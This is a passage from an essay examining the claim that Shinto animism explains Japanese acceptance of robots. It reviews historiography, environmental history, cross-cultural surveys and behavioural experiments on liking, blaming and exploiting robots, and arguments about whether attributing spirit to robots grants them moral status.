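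Proponents of the theory also disagree about whether animism survives in modern Japan. Green Shinto summarises the view of Umehara, Yasuda and like-minded scholars, who say that Western technology and ideas have made modern Japanese people largely forget their old awareness of nature. They propose an "animism renaissance" as the remedy. But if people have forgotten animism, it can't easily explain why they like robots now. Umesao had said that animism was still alive, in which case it needs no renaissance. Allison's phrase "animist unconscious" suggests a way to reconcile these views, since a belief that people have forgotten might still affect them. Anyone who argues this would have to say how an unconscious animist behaves differently from someone who simply enjoys *Astro Boy*.

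Some present-day animism is recent and can be traced to a known author. Yoneyama reports that Hayao Miyazaki, the director of *My Neighbour Totoro* and *Princess Mononoke*, says he worked out his philosophy of animism between 1982 and 1994, while drawing the comic *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*. People who grew up with his films may well have learned to imagine spirits in trees from them rather than from a shrine.

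Even critics of Japan's robot culture have repeated the older account. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has criticised Japanese roboticists for building conservative ideas about women into their machines, and Kureha relies on her work for that point. Yet in a 2010 article she named Shinto, "the native animistic beliefs about life and death", as the first reason why Japanese people see robots as benevolent. She wrote that vital forces called kami are present in everything, including dolls, cars and robots, and that robots are living things "within the Shinto universe". Gygi found almost the same passage in three of her articles. He objects that it assumes an unbroken belief, and that this egalitarian nature religion comes from the spiritual intellectuals, not from ancient precedent. Gygi shows that her account closely resembles Umehara's but doesn't trace citations from Umehara to Robertson,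 so it is unclear where she got the idea. Her criticisms of robot design don't depend on this explanation of why Japanese people welcome robots.

### Forests and whales

Environmental historians have found little sign that Japanese people treated animals and plants as companions. Such a history would have given Okuno's explanation of robot friendliness some support, whatever people called their religion. Conrad Totman's *The Green Archipelago* (1989) describes two periods of severe deforestation before Japan industrialised, one in antiquity and a worse one in early modern times. According to Totman, as summarised by Kureha, the forests survived because the shogunate and the villages restricted felling and planted trees. They did this because they needed timber, not because they loved nature.

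Katsutaka Hojo, another historian Kureha cites, argues that people had been cutting into the forests since the Jomon period, and that treeless landscapes were widespread from the late sixteenth century until modern times. Today's green hills date largely from after the Second World War, when the country planted huge numbers of cedars and people left the countryside. Hojo thinks the new trees made people forget that the hills had been bare.

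Yasuda himself produced some of the best evidence against the idea that the Japanese protected their forests. His doctoral research, published in English in 1978, used pollen to show that people of the Kofun period (about AD 250 to 700) destroyed the broadleaf forest around Osaka Bay. He blamed pottery production and the building of mounded tombs. His 1980 book called Japan a "forest nation" but still had a chapter on forest destruction. The subject later received little attention. *Environmental archaeology and eco-nativist discourse in modern Japan* counts 102 mentions of the Jomon period and two of the Kofun in twelve overviews by Yasuda, Umehara and Kawakatsu. The sample is small and hand-picked, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

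Reitan's *Value, Time, and Holism* describes how, in the early twentieth century too, forestry scholars and officials celebrated the "forest-loving" Japanese despite the record of deforestation. His article on ecology also covers problems that the later literature tends to omit, including pollution from the Ashio copper mine and the industrial diseases of the 1950s and 1960s.

None of this strictly refutes a claim about attitudes, since people can revere trees and still cut them down. The philosopher of religion Hiromasa Mase suggested that the Japanese appreciated nature with the senses and so did not see its destruction as a moral problem. If he is right, defenders of the four claims have a new difficulty. The feeling for nature may have been real, but it did not lead people to think a tree could be wronged, and extending it to robots would not lead them to think a robot could be.

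Japanese whaling communities held memorial rites for the animals they killed, and writers often cite these as proof that people and animals lived in harmony. Ikuo Nakamura, a scholar of religion, concluded that the rites came from awe and fear. He thought it unrealistic to suppose that people in ancient or medieval Japan already held a late-twentieth-century ideal of coexistence. His finding counts against the defender's claim of friendliness, but it supports the other half of the observation, that people saw spirit in things that were not human, because they would not have feared a whale's anger unless they thought it had a spirit. Such a tradition might have led people to treat a robot with caution, as the stories of vengeful tools also suggest.

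In 1994 the philosopher Masahiro Morioka defined "eco-nationalism" as the belief that spreading one's own nation's culture and values will solve the world's environmental problems. Hudson and colleagues note that the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki may have been the first to apply the label to Japan, in 1991. Morioka objected that the division into a technological West and a natural East is crude, and that European and American writers have for two hundred years urged people to live with nature. Kureha regards praise of techno-animism as the same idea applied to robots and other artefacts instead of nature.

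A 2015 survey suggests that the supposed difference is also hard to find today. Susumu Oyamada and colleagues asked people in several countries how they pictured nature. Chinese respondents leaned towards seeing it as a resource, and Koreans stood out for seeing it as a partner. The Japanese, like the Americans, tended to see it as scenery. If East Asian Buddhism made people companions of nature, as Okuno thought, the effect is strongest in Korea rather than Japan.

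### Keeping animism without the ancient belief

Some anthropologists have tried to keep what is interesting in techno-animism while dropping claims about what "the Japanese" believe. Jensen and Blok made the best-known attempt in *Techno-animism in Japan* (2013). They use actor-network theory, an approach associated with the French scholar Bruno Latour that describes both people and things as actors that affect one another. Jensen and Blok hoped that Shinto would broaden Latour's European and Catholic frame of reference.

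Jensen and Blok's main tool is the "cosmogram", a term they took from John Tresch, a historian of science. A cosmogram is an object that sets out a picture of the universe where everyone can see it, whereas a cosmology is such a picture in people's heads. By studying Shinto cosmograms, they hoped to describe how things affect collective life without guessing at anyone's private beliefs. They also argued that techno-animist thinking exists in both East and West. Their account improves on Umesao's and Okuno's, but it gives up most of the second claim, because if Europeans have techno-animism as well, Shinto can't be what sets Japanese people apart.

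Gygi agrees with them that Japanese culture is not fixed and that scholars attribute beliefs to people too freely, but he objects to the word "Shinto". Some of their examples, the memorial services that primate researchers hold for their monkeys, follow a Buddhist pattern. He also complains that they select their material to leave out Shinto's links with militarism, and that techno-animism remains "a belief about belief", meaning an idea about what other people think.

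His own account describes techniques, some ritual and some practical, that make a particular thing seem alive, rather than an ancient belief that spreads to new machines. Buddhist statues are his clearest example. A statue becomes a real presence of the Buddha after priests perform an "eye-opening" ceremony. For portraits of famous abbots, craftsmen mixed the dead man's ashes into the lacquer, often placed his bones inside and gave the statue crystal eyes so that worshippers could exchange looks with it. These efforts would have been unnecessary if people had thought that everything was already alive.

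Gygi sorts cases of animation, in which objects seem alive, along two scales. The first runs from closeness to opacity. At the close end, a skilled user and a tool, such as a calligrapher and a brush or a swordsman and a sword, become one, and the tool seems alive with the user's life. At the opaque end, a thing seems to have an inner life because people have no access to it. For example, some temples keep statues of the Buddha that they rarely or never show, and the secrecy adds to the statues' power.

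The second scale runs from docility, when a thing does what its user wants, to resistance, when it snaps, jams or stops working and at that moment seems to have a will. People everywhere experience objects this way. Gygi borrows the phrase "vehicular animism" from the anthropologist Alfred Gell, who used it for Western drivers who take a breakdown as an act of malice, though they know that a car has no intentions.

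The AIBO that pushed its head through a paper screen belongs near the resistant end. In Kubo's account, which Gygi follows, much depended on the owner, who ran over and freed the dog while the other owners laughed and looked worried. Kubo thinks people would have seen a malfunction if the owner had stayed seated. Other AIBOs ignored some people who asked for a paw because the pitch of their voices didn't trigger the voice recognition, and owners could take this for dislike. AIBO's character came from a poor sensor or microphone, an ordinary room, and an owner who had to keep rescuing it from stairs and corners. It also came partly from owners not being able to see how AIBO worked, which puts it towards the opaque end of the first scale.

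Kubo found that, over time, owners came to see AIBO very differently from how its engineers had expected. In a later article, *Plastic Comparison*, he describes how people made sense of the robot by comparing it with an advanced machine, a pet, a computer game and a member of the family, a list that does not include kami.

A 2008 play shows both the appeal and the limits of Gygi's scales. Hiroshi Ishiguro and the director Oriza Hirata staged twenty minutes of home life with two household robots, and most of the audience said afterwards that the robots seemed to have minds. Ishiguro credited the precise timing between robots and actors. Gygi points out that one of the robots refuses to work, and he thinks this made it seem like a person. Either could be right, and testing this would require staging the play again with an obedient robot. The scales are good for describing a case after it has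 happened, but they can't be used to predict when an audience will interpret a robot's refusal as a sign of will rather than a malfunction. They also don't show whether Japanese audiences differ from others, and Gygi doesn't claim that they do.

### What older practices might still explain

The modern origin of the theory doesn't prove that the past has no influence. Breen and Teeuwen think Kuroda's argument "creates as many questions as it solves". Many shrines have stood in the same place since classical or even prehistoric times. The eighth-century chronicles contain stories about kami that clearly don't come from Buddhism, and some modern rites continue documented ancient forms. When the state cult collapsed in 1945, the American-led occupation expected Shinto to disappear, but the number of shrines hardly fell because local people still wanted their festivals.

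These facts support the claim that particular shrines, stories and rites survived. Breen and Teeuwen deny that they form one coherent religion that continued from antiquity, since Buddhism and Chinese cosmology often shaped the shrines more than anything native did. Teeuwen suggests treating "Shinto" as a concept that people had to create anew in each period as they tried to impose order on this mix of traditions. On this view, the animist Shinto of the 1980s would be another such attempt, drawing on real shrines and stories.

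A more modest explanation could trace a single practice. In early modern Japan people held memorial rites for worn-out sewing needles, and in recent years owners of AIBO robot dogs have held funerals for them. A historian could ask which priests agreed to perform these funerals, what the priests took from older rites, and what the owners thought they were doing. The historian might find that an old custom gave owners a ready way to say goodbye to a machine. That finding would not show that the custom made them like the machine in the first place, and it would not be evidence about the many Japanese people who have never owned a robot dog.

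Kureha also leaves the question open. Some evidence suggests that Japanese people are more willing than others to say that objects can have souls, but nobody has shown how this tendency arose or whether it has affected the use of robots. Kureha thinks religion alone is not enough of an explanation and suggests that historians of technology and anthropologists study the question.

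## What surveys and experiments show

The first of the four claims is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask people in several countries the same questions about robots, and they have done so since the mid-2000s. The early studies mostly measured whether people liked robots or felt at ease with them. Larger studies later compared whether people in different countries think it is wrong to mistreat a robot.

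### Liking robots

In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published an online survey comparing attitudes toward robots in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The questionnaire covered interacting with robots, their influence on society, and the emotions people feel when dealing with them. Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and Mexicans the most negative. Japanese respondents worried about robots' possible effects on society and about the emotional side of dealing with them. Bartneck's team suggested that people in Japan see real robots more often, especially in the media, and so know their shortcomings better.

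MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho point out in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2008) that Bartneck's team recruited from groups with special interests, such as online robot forums. A comparison of robot enthusiasts in two countries is weak evidence about other people in those countries.

In 2008 Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues compared university students' views of robots in Japan, South Korea and the United States. According to Kureha, the Korean and American students had both positive and negative images of robots, while the Japanese students did not hold either very strongly. This does not look like much evidence that the Japanese love robots, though someone defending that claim could say that weak feelings are what Tezuka meant by "quiet acceptance".

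MacDorman and colleagues worried that respondents unsure of their own attitudes might just repeat the popular view of Japan as friendly to robots. They therefore combined direct questions with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones probably associates robots with unpleasant things.

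The researchers gave a questionnaire and a timed test to academics, 479 at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. Because 95 per cent of the Japanese group were men, they reported results for men and women separately. On a scale from −3 (a strong preference for people) to +3 (a strong preference for robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. The Japanese men also said they felt slightly warmer towards robots than the American men did. In the timed test, however, both groups associated pleasant words more strongly with people than with robots, and by the same margin. Both groups also associated weapons more strongly with robots than with people, the Americans somewhat more so.

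Kureha suggests that Japanese society may put more pressure on people to speak well of robots. That would fit the results on liking but not those on threat, where stated and implicit attitudes differed more among the Americans. The Americans described people as more threatening than robots, yet implicitly linked robots with weapons. A timed test may also measure associations common in a person's culture rather than the person's own beliefs. MacDorman and colleagues seem right to conclude that the differences between the two groups were too small to show that Japan is a robot-loving society.

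The researchers also found that people who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them than people who knew more. They suspected that the first group was imagining film characters, while some of the second group were thinking of laboratory equipment. If so, people in two countries could give different answers because they have different machines in mind.

Studies of humanoid robots, which are roughly human-shaped, have not produced consistent results either. In 2014 Haring and colleagues found that Japanese and European students were equally positive about robots in general, but the Japanese students had a stronger preference for humanoids. This agrees with the survey in which British respondents felt more negative about humanoids than Japanese respondents did. In 2017, however, Kamide and Arai compared how secure people in Japan and the United States felt about humanoids, and the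 Americans rated them as more comfortable, more controllable and more capable. Kureha, who summarises these studies, adds that a Japanese preference for humanoids would not support techno-animism anyway. If people are friendly to robots because they believe everything has a spirit, a robot's shape shouldn't matter.

In the newest comparison, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), Zeng, Fechner and colleagues showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The robot was about a metre long and looked nothing like a person. Acceptance averaged 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = .045), and since it was one of 21 comparisons, it could easily be due to chance. The results on threat are firmer. Japanese respondents rated the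 robot's emotional threat at 3.19 out of 7, against 2.38 in Germany, and the gap for physical threat was similar. They also reported less experience with robots than the Germans did, so Bartneck's suggestion that familiarity makes Japanese people wary doesn't fit this case.

### Souls in objects

Kureha finds more support for the other half of the first claim, that Japanese people see spirit in robots. In 1999 Yamagata published a comparison of school and university students in Japan, Britain and Ireland. More of the Japanese students agreed that both living and non-living things have life or a spirit. In 2020 Takahashi reported a similar difference between Japanese and American students on whether a soul can dwell in an object.

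Both surveys asked for considered opinions, but people everywhere also react to things as if they were alive without thinking about it. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people moving geometric shapes, and the viewers treated the shapes as living creatures. Kureha notes that nobody then tries to feed the shapes. Such reactions don't show that everyone is an animist, and it would be equally wrong to count them as evidence of animism only when the viewer is Japanese.

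A considered opinion about objects in general may still have little to do with robots. Someone can agree that a soul may dwell in her grandmother's comb and have no view about factory machinery. MacDorman and colleagues mention interviews in which Japanese robot researchers often gave Shinto animism as a reason why Japan accepts robots, though none admitted to believing in it. Their own views were closer to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. This is an example of what Gygi calls "a belief about belief".

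### Blaming a robot

Some evidence that writers cite on moral status concerns robots as wrongdoers rather than victims. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) told participants about a runaway train carrying four miners. A repairman, or in other versions an advanced repair robot, could save the miners by taking an action that would kill a fifth person. Participants said whether the action was permissible, learned what the repairman or robot had done, and then said how much blame he or it deserved.

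In the second of two experiments, the final analysis included 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers. In both countries, people blamed the robot more than the man for failing to act. The Japanese participants thought it more permissible for the robot to intervene (51 per cent) than for the man (40 per cent), while the Americans made no such distinction. Some participants refused to judge the robot, saying it was only a machine or its makers were responsible. About 19 per cent of the Japanese participants who read about the robot did this, compared with 25 per cent of the Americans.

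These results are about moral agents, not moral patients, though later writers sometimes treat them as evidence about both. People can blame something without believing it can suffer, as they do when they blame an oil company for a spill.

One part of the experiment does bear on whether robots are moral patients. Komatsu and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that robots can feel fear, pain and joy. The Japanese average was 3.45 and the American average was 2.17, so the Japanese participants were more willing to attribute feelings to robots but on average still disagreed that robots have them. The groups also differed in age and occupation, since the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 and the Americans were workers with an average age of 37.

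### Mistreating a robot

The strongest survey evidence for a Japanese difference comes from a 2023 study by Ikari, Sato and colleagues, including the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro. *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. It adapted a standard set of short stories in which one person hurts or insults another, replacing the victim with a robot. In the thirteen adapted stories, people shoot at a robot with a pellet gun, leave one out in the rain, swerve a car to run one over, or tell one that it is too ugly to stand at an entrance. Respondents saw pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated each act from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). The study calls the resulting measure "moral care" for robots.

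Moral care was 0.54 standard deviations higher in Japan, a medium-sized difference by the usual conventions of psychology. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent would object more strongly than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time. The averages clearly differ, but the two groups' responses overlap considerably.

A high rating doesn't show that a respondent thinks the robot itself is wronged. She may object to leaving a robot in the rain because it was expensive, or to shooting at it because it belongs to somebody. The survey also had no questions about human victims and measured empathy instead, so it is hard to tell whether the Japanese respondents were stricter about robots in particular or about cruelty and rudeness in general. Komatsu's results give some reason to doubt that they were stricter in general, because his Japanese participants assigned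 less blame overall than the Americans did.

Ikari and colleagues began from the theory that Shinto is an animistic religion and that animism makes robots welcome in Japan. They cite Gygi for part of this, although he criticizes that idea in his chapter. They tested the theory with two measures. The first covers animistic habits, such as giving a possession a name, pitying an old one when throwing it away, or feeling that a hand-made object contains part of its maker's soul. For the second, on anthropomorphism, respondents rate how far things such as cars, robots, mountains and fish have intentions, emotions or minds of their own.

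Japan and the United States did not differ significantly in animistic habits (p = .626) or anthropomorphism (p = .401). With nearly 3,800 participants, a large difference would probably have shown up, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for animism runs only from 0.08 standard deviations higher in Japan to 0.05 higher in the United States. Any difference in the averages is therefore probably tiny.

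This makes it hard to attribute the gap to animism. A trait can explain a difference between two countries only if they differ in its average level or in how strongly it affects the outcome. Within Japan, respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on animism scored about 0.19 higher on moral care, with age, empathy and several other factors held constant (β = .19). But the Japanese average for animism was only about 0.02 standard deviations above the American one. Given that association, the difference in animism would account for a gap in care of less than 0.01, while the actual gap is about 0.5.

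The exception in the example also applies to animism, which might matter more in Japan. In the United States, respondents with higher animism scores cared slightly less about robots (β = −.06 in the article's text and −.07 in its appendix). The article suggests that an animist in Japan wonders whether a robot can think and feel, whereas an American, used to a sharp line between people and machines, finds a human-like robot disturbing, but it says this needs more research. If this is right, animism could still contribute to the gap, but through the conclusions Japanese respondents drew from seeing spirit in things rather than through how much spirit they saw. That is a different theory from the one Kitano and the roboticists put forward, and its defenders would have to explain why the same attitude leads to different conclusions.

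A defender could also object to how the study measured animism. It omitted the third part of the original scale for animistic habits, on divinity in nature, because that part was too closely tied to Shinto. This made the comparison fairer to Americans, who might be animists without following Shinto, but it also removed the questions on which Japanese respondents were most likely to score higher. The results therefore don't show that people in the two countries hold equally Shinto-like beliefs about mountains and trees. They do cover possessions and machines, which the first claim is about.

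The article calls anthropocentrism, the view that human beings are the centre and purpose of the world, the "main driver" of the difference between the countries. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on it, and within the United States people who scored higher cared less about robots (β = −.22). The effect was also present in Japan but much weaker, at −.06. That figure comes from the appendix; the main text describes the effect as negative but prints .06, evidently missing the minus sign.

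By the same multiplication, anthropocentrism would account for roughly a seventh of the gap in moral care with the American coefficient, and less than a twentieth with the Japanese one. That is more than animism accounts for, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. Empathy makes the gap harder to explain. Americans scored higher on empathic concern, and in both countries people with more of it cared more about robots, so one would have expected the Americans to object more.

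The paper's regressions also don't test the gap between the countries directly. In the main models, the coefficient for country is almost exactly zero, even though the raw scores differ by half a standard deviation. This suggests that the scores were first rescaled within each country, which removes the gap before the analysis. The models can still show which people care more about robots than others in their country do.

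This makes them useful for testing the religious explanation, since they compare Japanese people with one another. Respondents reported how many times a year they visited a temple, shrine or church before the pandemic. Among Japanese respondents of similar age, sex and education, the number of visits made no detectable difference to moral care (β = −.02). Belief in God, spirits, souls and the like was associated with slightly more care in Japan (β = .08) and slightly less in the United States (β = −.07). Adding animism and anthropocentrism to the model eliminated the effect of belief. Supernatural belief may therefore have some influence on care in Japan through animism, but there is no sign that visiting shrines makes people kinder to robots. Three-quarters of the Japanese respondents said they were not religious, and 2 per cent named Shinto as their religion.

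### Whether the answers are comparable

The result on animism seems to conflict with the student surveys that Kureha cites, in which Japanese students more often said that objects can have souls. Different wording may explain this. Yamagata and Takahashi asked people whether they agreed with a general statement about souls, while most of Ikari's questions on animistic habits concern feelings and everyday behaviour. An American who would reject the statement may still name her car and apologise to it. If so, the countries differ more in what people will say about objects than in how they treat them.

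Another possibility is that people in the two countries use rating scales differently. Some respondents avoid the ends of a scale, and others tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In Ikari's data, Japanese scores varied less than American ones on both animism and moral care. This might reflect real agreement among Japanese people or a reluctance to choose extreme answers. Americans who scored higher on animism also tended to score higher on anthropocentrism, even though animism is supposed to blur the line between people and things and anthropocentrism is supposed to sharpen it. Some of these respondents may just have been inclined to agree.

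Translation adds further uncertainty. In the question list that Ikari and colleagues printed, a schoolgirl fires the pellet gun in the English version, but an unspecified person fires it in the Japanese. One English statement about a spiritual realm appears twice, the second time beside a Japanese statement about life after death. The list also pairs several questions on empathy with Japanese questions that have a different meaning, though this may be a layout mistake. Even a correct translation can shift the meaning. The Japanese version uses *kokoro* for "mind", but the word also means "heart", so a Japanese respondent who says a computer has some *kokoro* is not necessarily saying that it thinks.

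Such errors could hide a real difference in animism and could also exaggerate the difference in moral care. Researchers can reduce the problem by observing what people do when money is at stake.

### Exploiting a machine

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 newly recruited people in Japan with 604 people in the United States from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Each participant played one round of one of two games, against either another person or an AI program. The researchers told those who faced the program that its developers were designing it to care about outcomes much as people do.

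In the Trust game, the first player either ends the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or trusts the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each does better by defecting if the other cooperates, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Participants' points were worth real money, but the program's points benefited nobody.

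The clearest result comes from second players in the Trust game, who already knew that their partner had trusted them.

| Participants who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with AI | US, with a human | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

American participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would but took advantage of it anyway, so distrust doesn't explain their behaviour. Japanese participants took advantage of the AI much less. The difference between the countries was statistically significant in the Trust game and in the two games combined, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

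The description of the exploitation of machines as "absent in Japan" in the article's summary goes too far. In the Trust game, Japanese participants cooperated with the AI ten percentage points less often than with people. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they saw across both games. Japanese people may well exploit machines a little more than they exploit each other, but there is considerably better evidence that they exploit machines less than Americans do.

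After the game, participants rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Among those who had exploited a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, while Japanese participants felt similarly whether they had exploited a person or an AI. These figures cover only people who chose the selfish option, and in the Trust game fewer people in Japan than in the United States chose it against the AI. The Japanese group therefore probably excluded more of the most scrupulous people, which makes its higher guilt more striking. Karpus and colleagues also checked whether the Japanese participants used the scale differently. When both partners had cooperated, the Japanese participants reported strong emotions as readily as the Americans did.

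Animism appears in the article only as background. The authors mention Japan's "historical affinity for animism" and a Buddhist belief that objects can have souls, and say that these have led people to assume that the Japanese are more caring towards robots. They asked participants how religious they were, and found no systematic connection with cooperation, but did not ask about souls, spirits or the inner life of the program. Anyone who cites the experiment as proof of Japanese animism is adding an explanation that the researchers did not test.

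Karpus and colleagues think their results may mean that Japanese people are more likely to consider robots moral patients, but they say researchers still have to investigate this. They draw partly on Komatsu's work, which is mainly about blame. They also give two explanations that don't involve moral status. Japanese participants may care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or they may be more likely to imagine a person who gains or loses by the machine's result, in which case they would feel guilty towards that person and not the machine.

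### Which differences hold up

The evidence that Japanese people like robots more than other people do is weak. Results vary with the comparison country, the type of robot and the participants, and in several studies Americans or Germans were more positive. The difference in moral concern between Japan and the United States is better established. Ikari's and Karpus's teams both found it, using different methods. Their studies complement each other because Ikari's is much larger, while Karpus's measures behaviour and includes a comparison with human partners.

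These findings can all be true because liking a thing and thinking it wrong to harm it are different attitudes. A commuter in Osaka may find a cleaning robot slightly threatening and still disapprove of someone who kicks it. A survey of how welcome robots are is therefore poor evidence about their moral status, whichever country welcomes them most.

The two strongest studies compare only Japan and the United States, so it is also unclear which country is the unusual one. Karpus and colleagues note that people in Britain also exploit cooperative machines, and they cite research in China in which people thought it more acceptable to bully a self-driving car than a car with a human driver. The Chinese result fits poorly with Okuno's view, which attributed friendliness towards machines to the Buddhism of East Asia as a whole.

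None of the studies shows that higher levels of animism produce the Japanese concern for robots. Some of the usual explanations also fit Karpus's experiment poorly, because the partner was a program with no face or body. Kitano's account concerns tools that people own, use for years and finally take to a temple, and it seems hard to apply to an anonymous partner that a participant meets once on a website. A general reluctance to take advantage of a partner, or a habit of thinking about the people behind a machine, would explain the result more simply. Researchers could test the second idea by telling some participants that a person will receive the program's winnings and others that nobody will.

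Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and Ikari's respondents looked at pictures of humanoid robots. Today many people's main experience of AI is a chatbot that talks fluently and may describe feelings of its own. People who would never have attributed a mind to the program in Karpus's game might attribute one to a chatbot, which could narrow or widen the gap between the countries.

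## Whether seeing spirit in a robot gives it moral status

Even if the surveys had found far more animism in Japan than in the United States, the third claim, that seeing spirit in a thing grants it moral status, would still need its own argument. People who write about Japanese robots rarely give one. They tend to treat four attitudes as one: sensing something lively in a machine, believing that it has a spirit, treating it kindly, and holding that people can wrong it. Only the last is a view about the machine's moral status, and a person can have the other three without holding it.

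People who build robots sometimes respond to them as if they were alive. Gygi quotes Kazutaka Hasumi, who developed the humanoid robot Pepper for SoftBank. Hasumi knows that Pepper is not alive, yet catches himself treating it gently and finding it cute. Ishiguro had a stronger reaction to the Geminoid, an android he built as a copy of himself. When somebody moved its head or opened its mechanism, he felt as if it were happening to him. He had a vivid sense that the android was alive, but he was the one who felt the discomfort.

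### Spirits that people throw away

Belief in a spirit need not lead to kindness, as the medieval stories of *tsukumogami* show. The best-known is an illustrated tale that was circulating by 1485, when a courtier noted in his diary that he had seen a set of the scrolls. Reider (2009) translated it into English in *Tsukumogami ki 付喪神記 (The Record of Tool Specters)*. The tale opens with a rule that tools receive souls after a hundred years and then trick people. Because households believe this, they throw out their old tools before the New Year, while the tools are still a year short of a hundred.

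The discarded tools hold a meeting. They complain that their owners, instead of rewarding their years of faithful service, left them in the alleys for oxen and horses to kick. A Buddhist rosary advises them to answer hostility with benevolence, and a club beats it almost to death. At New Year the tools turn into specters and settle near the capital to be close to the people and animals they eat. Buddhist guardian spirits eventually defeat them but spare them on condition that they convert. They become monks, with the rosary as their teacher, and finally Buddhas.

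A defender of the third claim could fairly point out that these tools think their owners have wronged them. Somebody in fifteenth-century Japan could imagine how a badly treated tool might feel, and expected an audience to understand. But the tools have their grievance before they have souls. At the meeting, a learned scroll called Professor Classical Chinese Literature still describes the group as "inanimate beings" who will receive souls if they wait for the right night. Their complaint is about years of service without reward, which their souls later give them the power to avenge. This is limited evidence, since the story is a comedy and tools that can hold a meeting are already animate in some sense.

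Reider (2009) shows in *Animating Objects* that many of the tale's details are puns and parodies. She thinks the tale's main purpose was to promote Shingon, an esoteric school of Buddhism. If even murderous utensils can attain Buddhahood through Shingon, so can the reader. The narrator never criticises people for throwing away their tools.

The narrator criticises scholars of rival Buddhist schools, who believed that gods or demons had taken possession of the tools and asked how inanimate objects could have souls. Both sides accepted that there were spirits in the tools. But on the scholars' view, a spirit only occupied the tool, so someone who smashed a pot might anger a demon without wronging the pot. Reider adds that many people outside the monasteries probably saw tools as less sentient than plants. Even the specters decide to worship the god who transformed them because otherwise they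 would be no better than "nonsentient beings like trees and rocks". They thus draw a line between persons and things, which some writers say Japanese tradition does not do.

### Children who kicked a robot

A 2016 study by Nomura and colleagues found that children can see a robot as human-like and still abuse it. The researchers placed a robot in the hallway of a shopping mall, where some children insulted it, kept blocking its path, and sometimes kicked and punched it. Over 13 days, the team interviewed children whose abuse had included physical contact, and obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine. Most of them considered the robot human-like and had abused it because they enjoyed it or were curious about how it would react. About half believed that the robot could perceive what they were doing.

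Kureha uses this result to answer an argument for techno-animism, that people who see life or a mind in robots will stop abusing them. Kate Darling, who works on robot ethics, has similarly suggested that encouraging people to anthropomorphise robots could reduce abuse. The interviews show that seeing a robot as human-like doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They can't show whether it makes good behaviour more likely, because the researchers interviewed only children who had misbehaved, and the children who walked past politely may have thought the robot even more human-like.

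The interviews also don't establish whether the children thought they were wronging the robot. Children who bully one another usually know that it hurts, and a six-year-old who kicks a robot to see it react may likewise believe that the robot minds. The study shows that children can believe a robot has a mind and still mistreat it, but not whether those children also believed it had moral status.

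An earlier experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) came closer to measuring views on moral status. Ninety children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in a game and put it in a closet, although it objected. In interviews afterwards, most of the children attributed feelings to Robovie and thought it deserved fair treatment, but most also thought it was all right to buy and sell it. If these children saw Robovie as a moral patient, they saw it as one that a person could own, which is much less than people usually mean by a robot person.

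People can also avoid harming a robot for reasons unrelated to its interests. In a later laboratory experiment, Nishiwaki and others programmed a robot to show three kinds of anger when children obstructed it. Furious anger reduced the obstruction, while quiet anger and scolding did not. The furious robot may have frightened the children. The householders in the medieval tale had a similar motive for being careful about old tools.

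### Liking a robot because it has no ego

Some people like robots because they think robots lack an ego. In 2017 Gygi and a Japanese friend, Jun, went to a dance performance in London that included several child-sized Nao robots, which often fell over. Jun said afterwards that he would have preferred the robots without the human dancers, and that watching them stand up and fall down had left him feeling "enormously healed". He found them cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and so no selfishness. Gygi notes that Jun took these terms from a Buddhist theory of mind.

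Gygi concludes that the robots attracted Jun because they had no inner life. On that reading, Jun's affection counts against the third claim, since a thing with no inner life cannot be hurt. But Jun may have meant only that the robots were free of selfishness, and in Buddhist thought a being without selfishness can still suffer. Gygi also reports that Jun felt a Nao was trying very hard to do what people asked. Jun's remark shows only that a person can be very fond of robots without thinking of them as persons like himself.

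The android ASUNA is a clearer case. At a public event, a disabled visitor wept with joy because ASUNA kept looking at them steadily. The visitor suspected that people who looked away were distressed by what they saw, and felt stared at when people kept looking. ASUNA had no hidden judgements, so its gaze was a relief. The visitor might have lost that comfort if they had come to believe that ASUNA had a mind.

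### The memorial services for AIBO

The memorial services for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are the strongest evidence that some Japanese people see robots as more than things. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) gives the fullest account of them. Sony discontinued AIBO in 2006 and later stopped repairing old models, which left many owners distraught. Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee, set up a repair company, A-FUN, whose staff call repairs "surgery" and the robots that supply spare parts "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to give up a dog that was beyond repair, so Norimatsu asked for help from Bungen Ōi, a Buddhist priest he had heard on local radio. Ōi held the first service in 2015.

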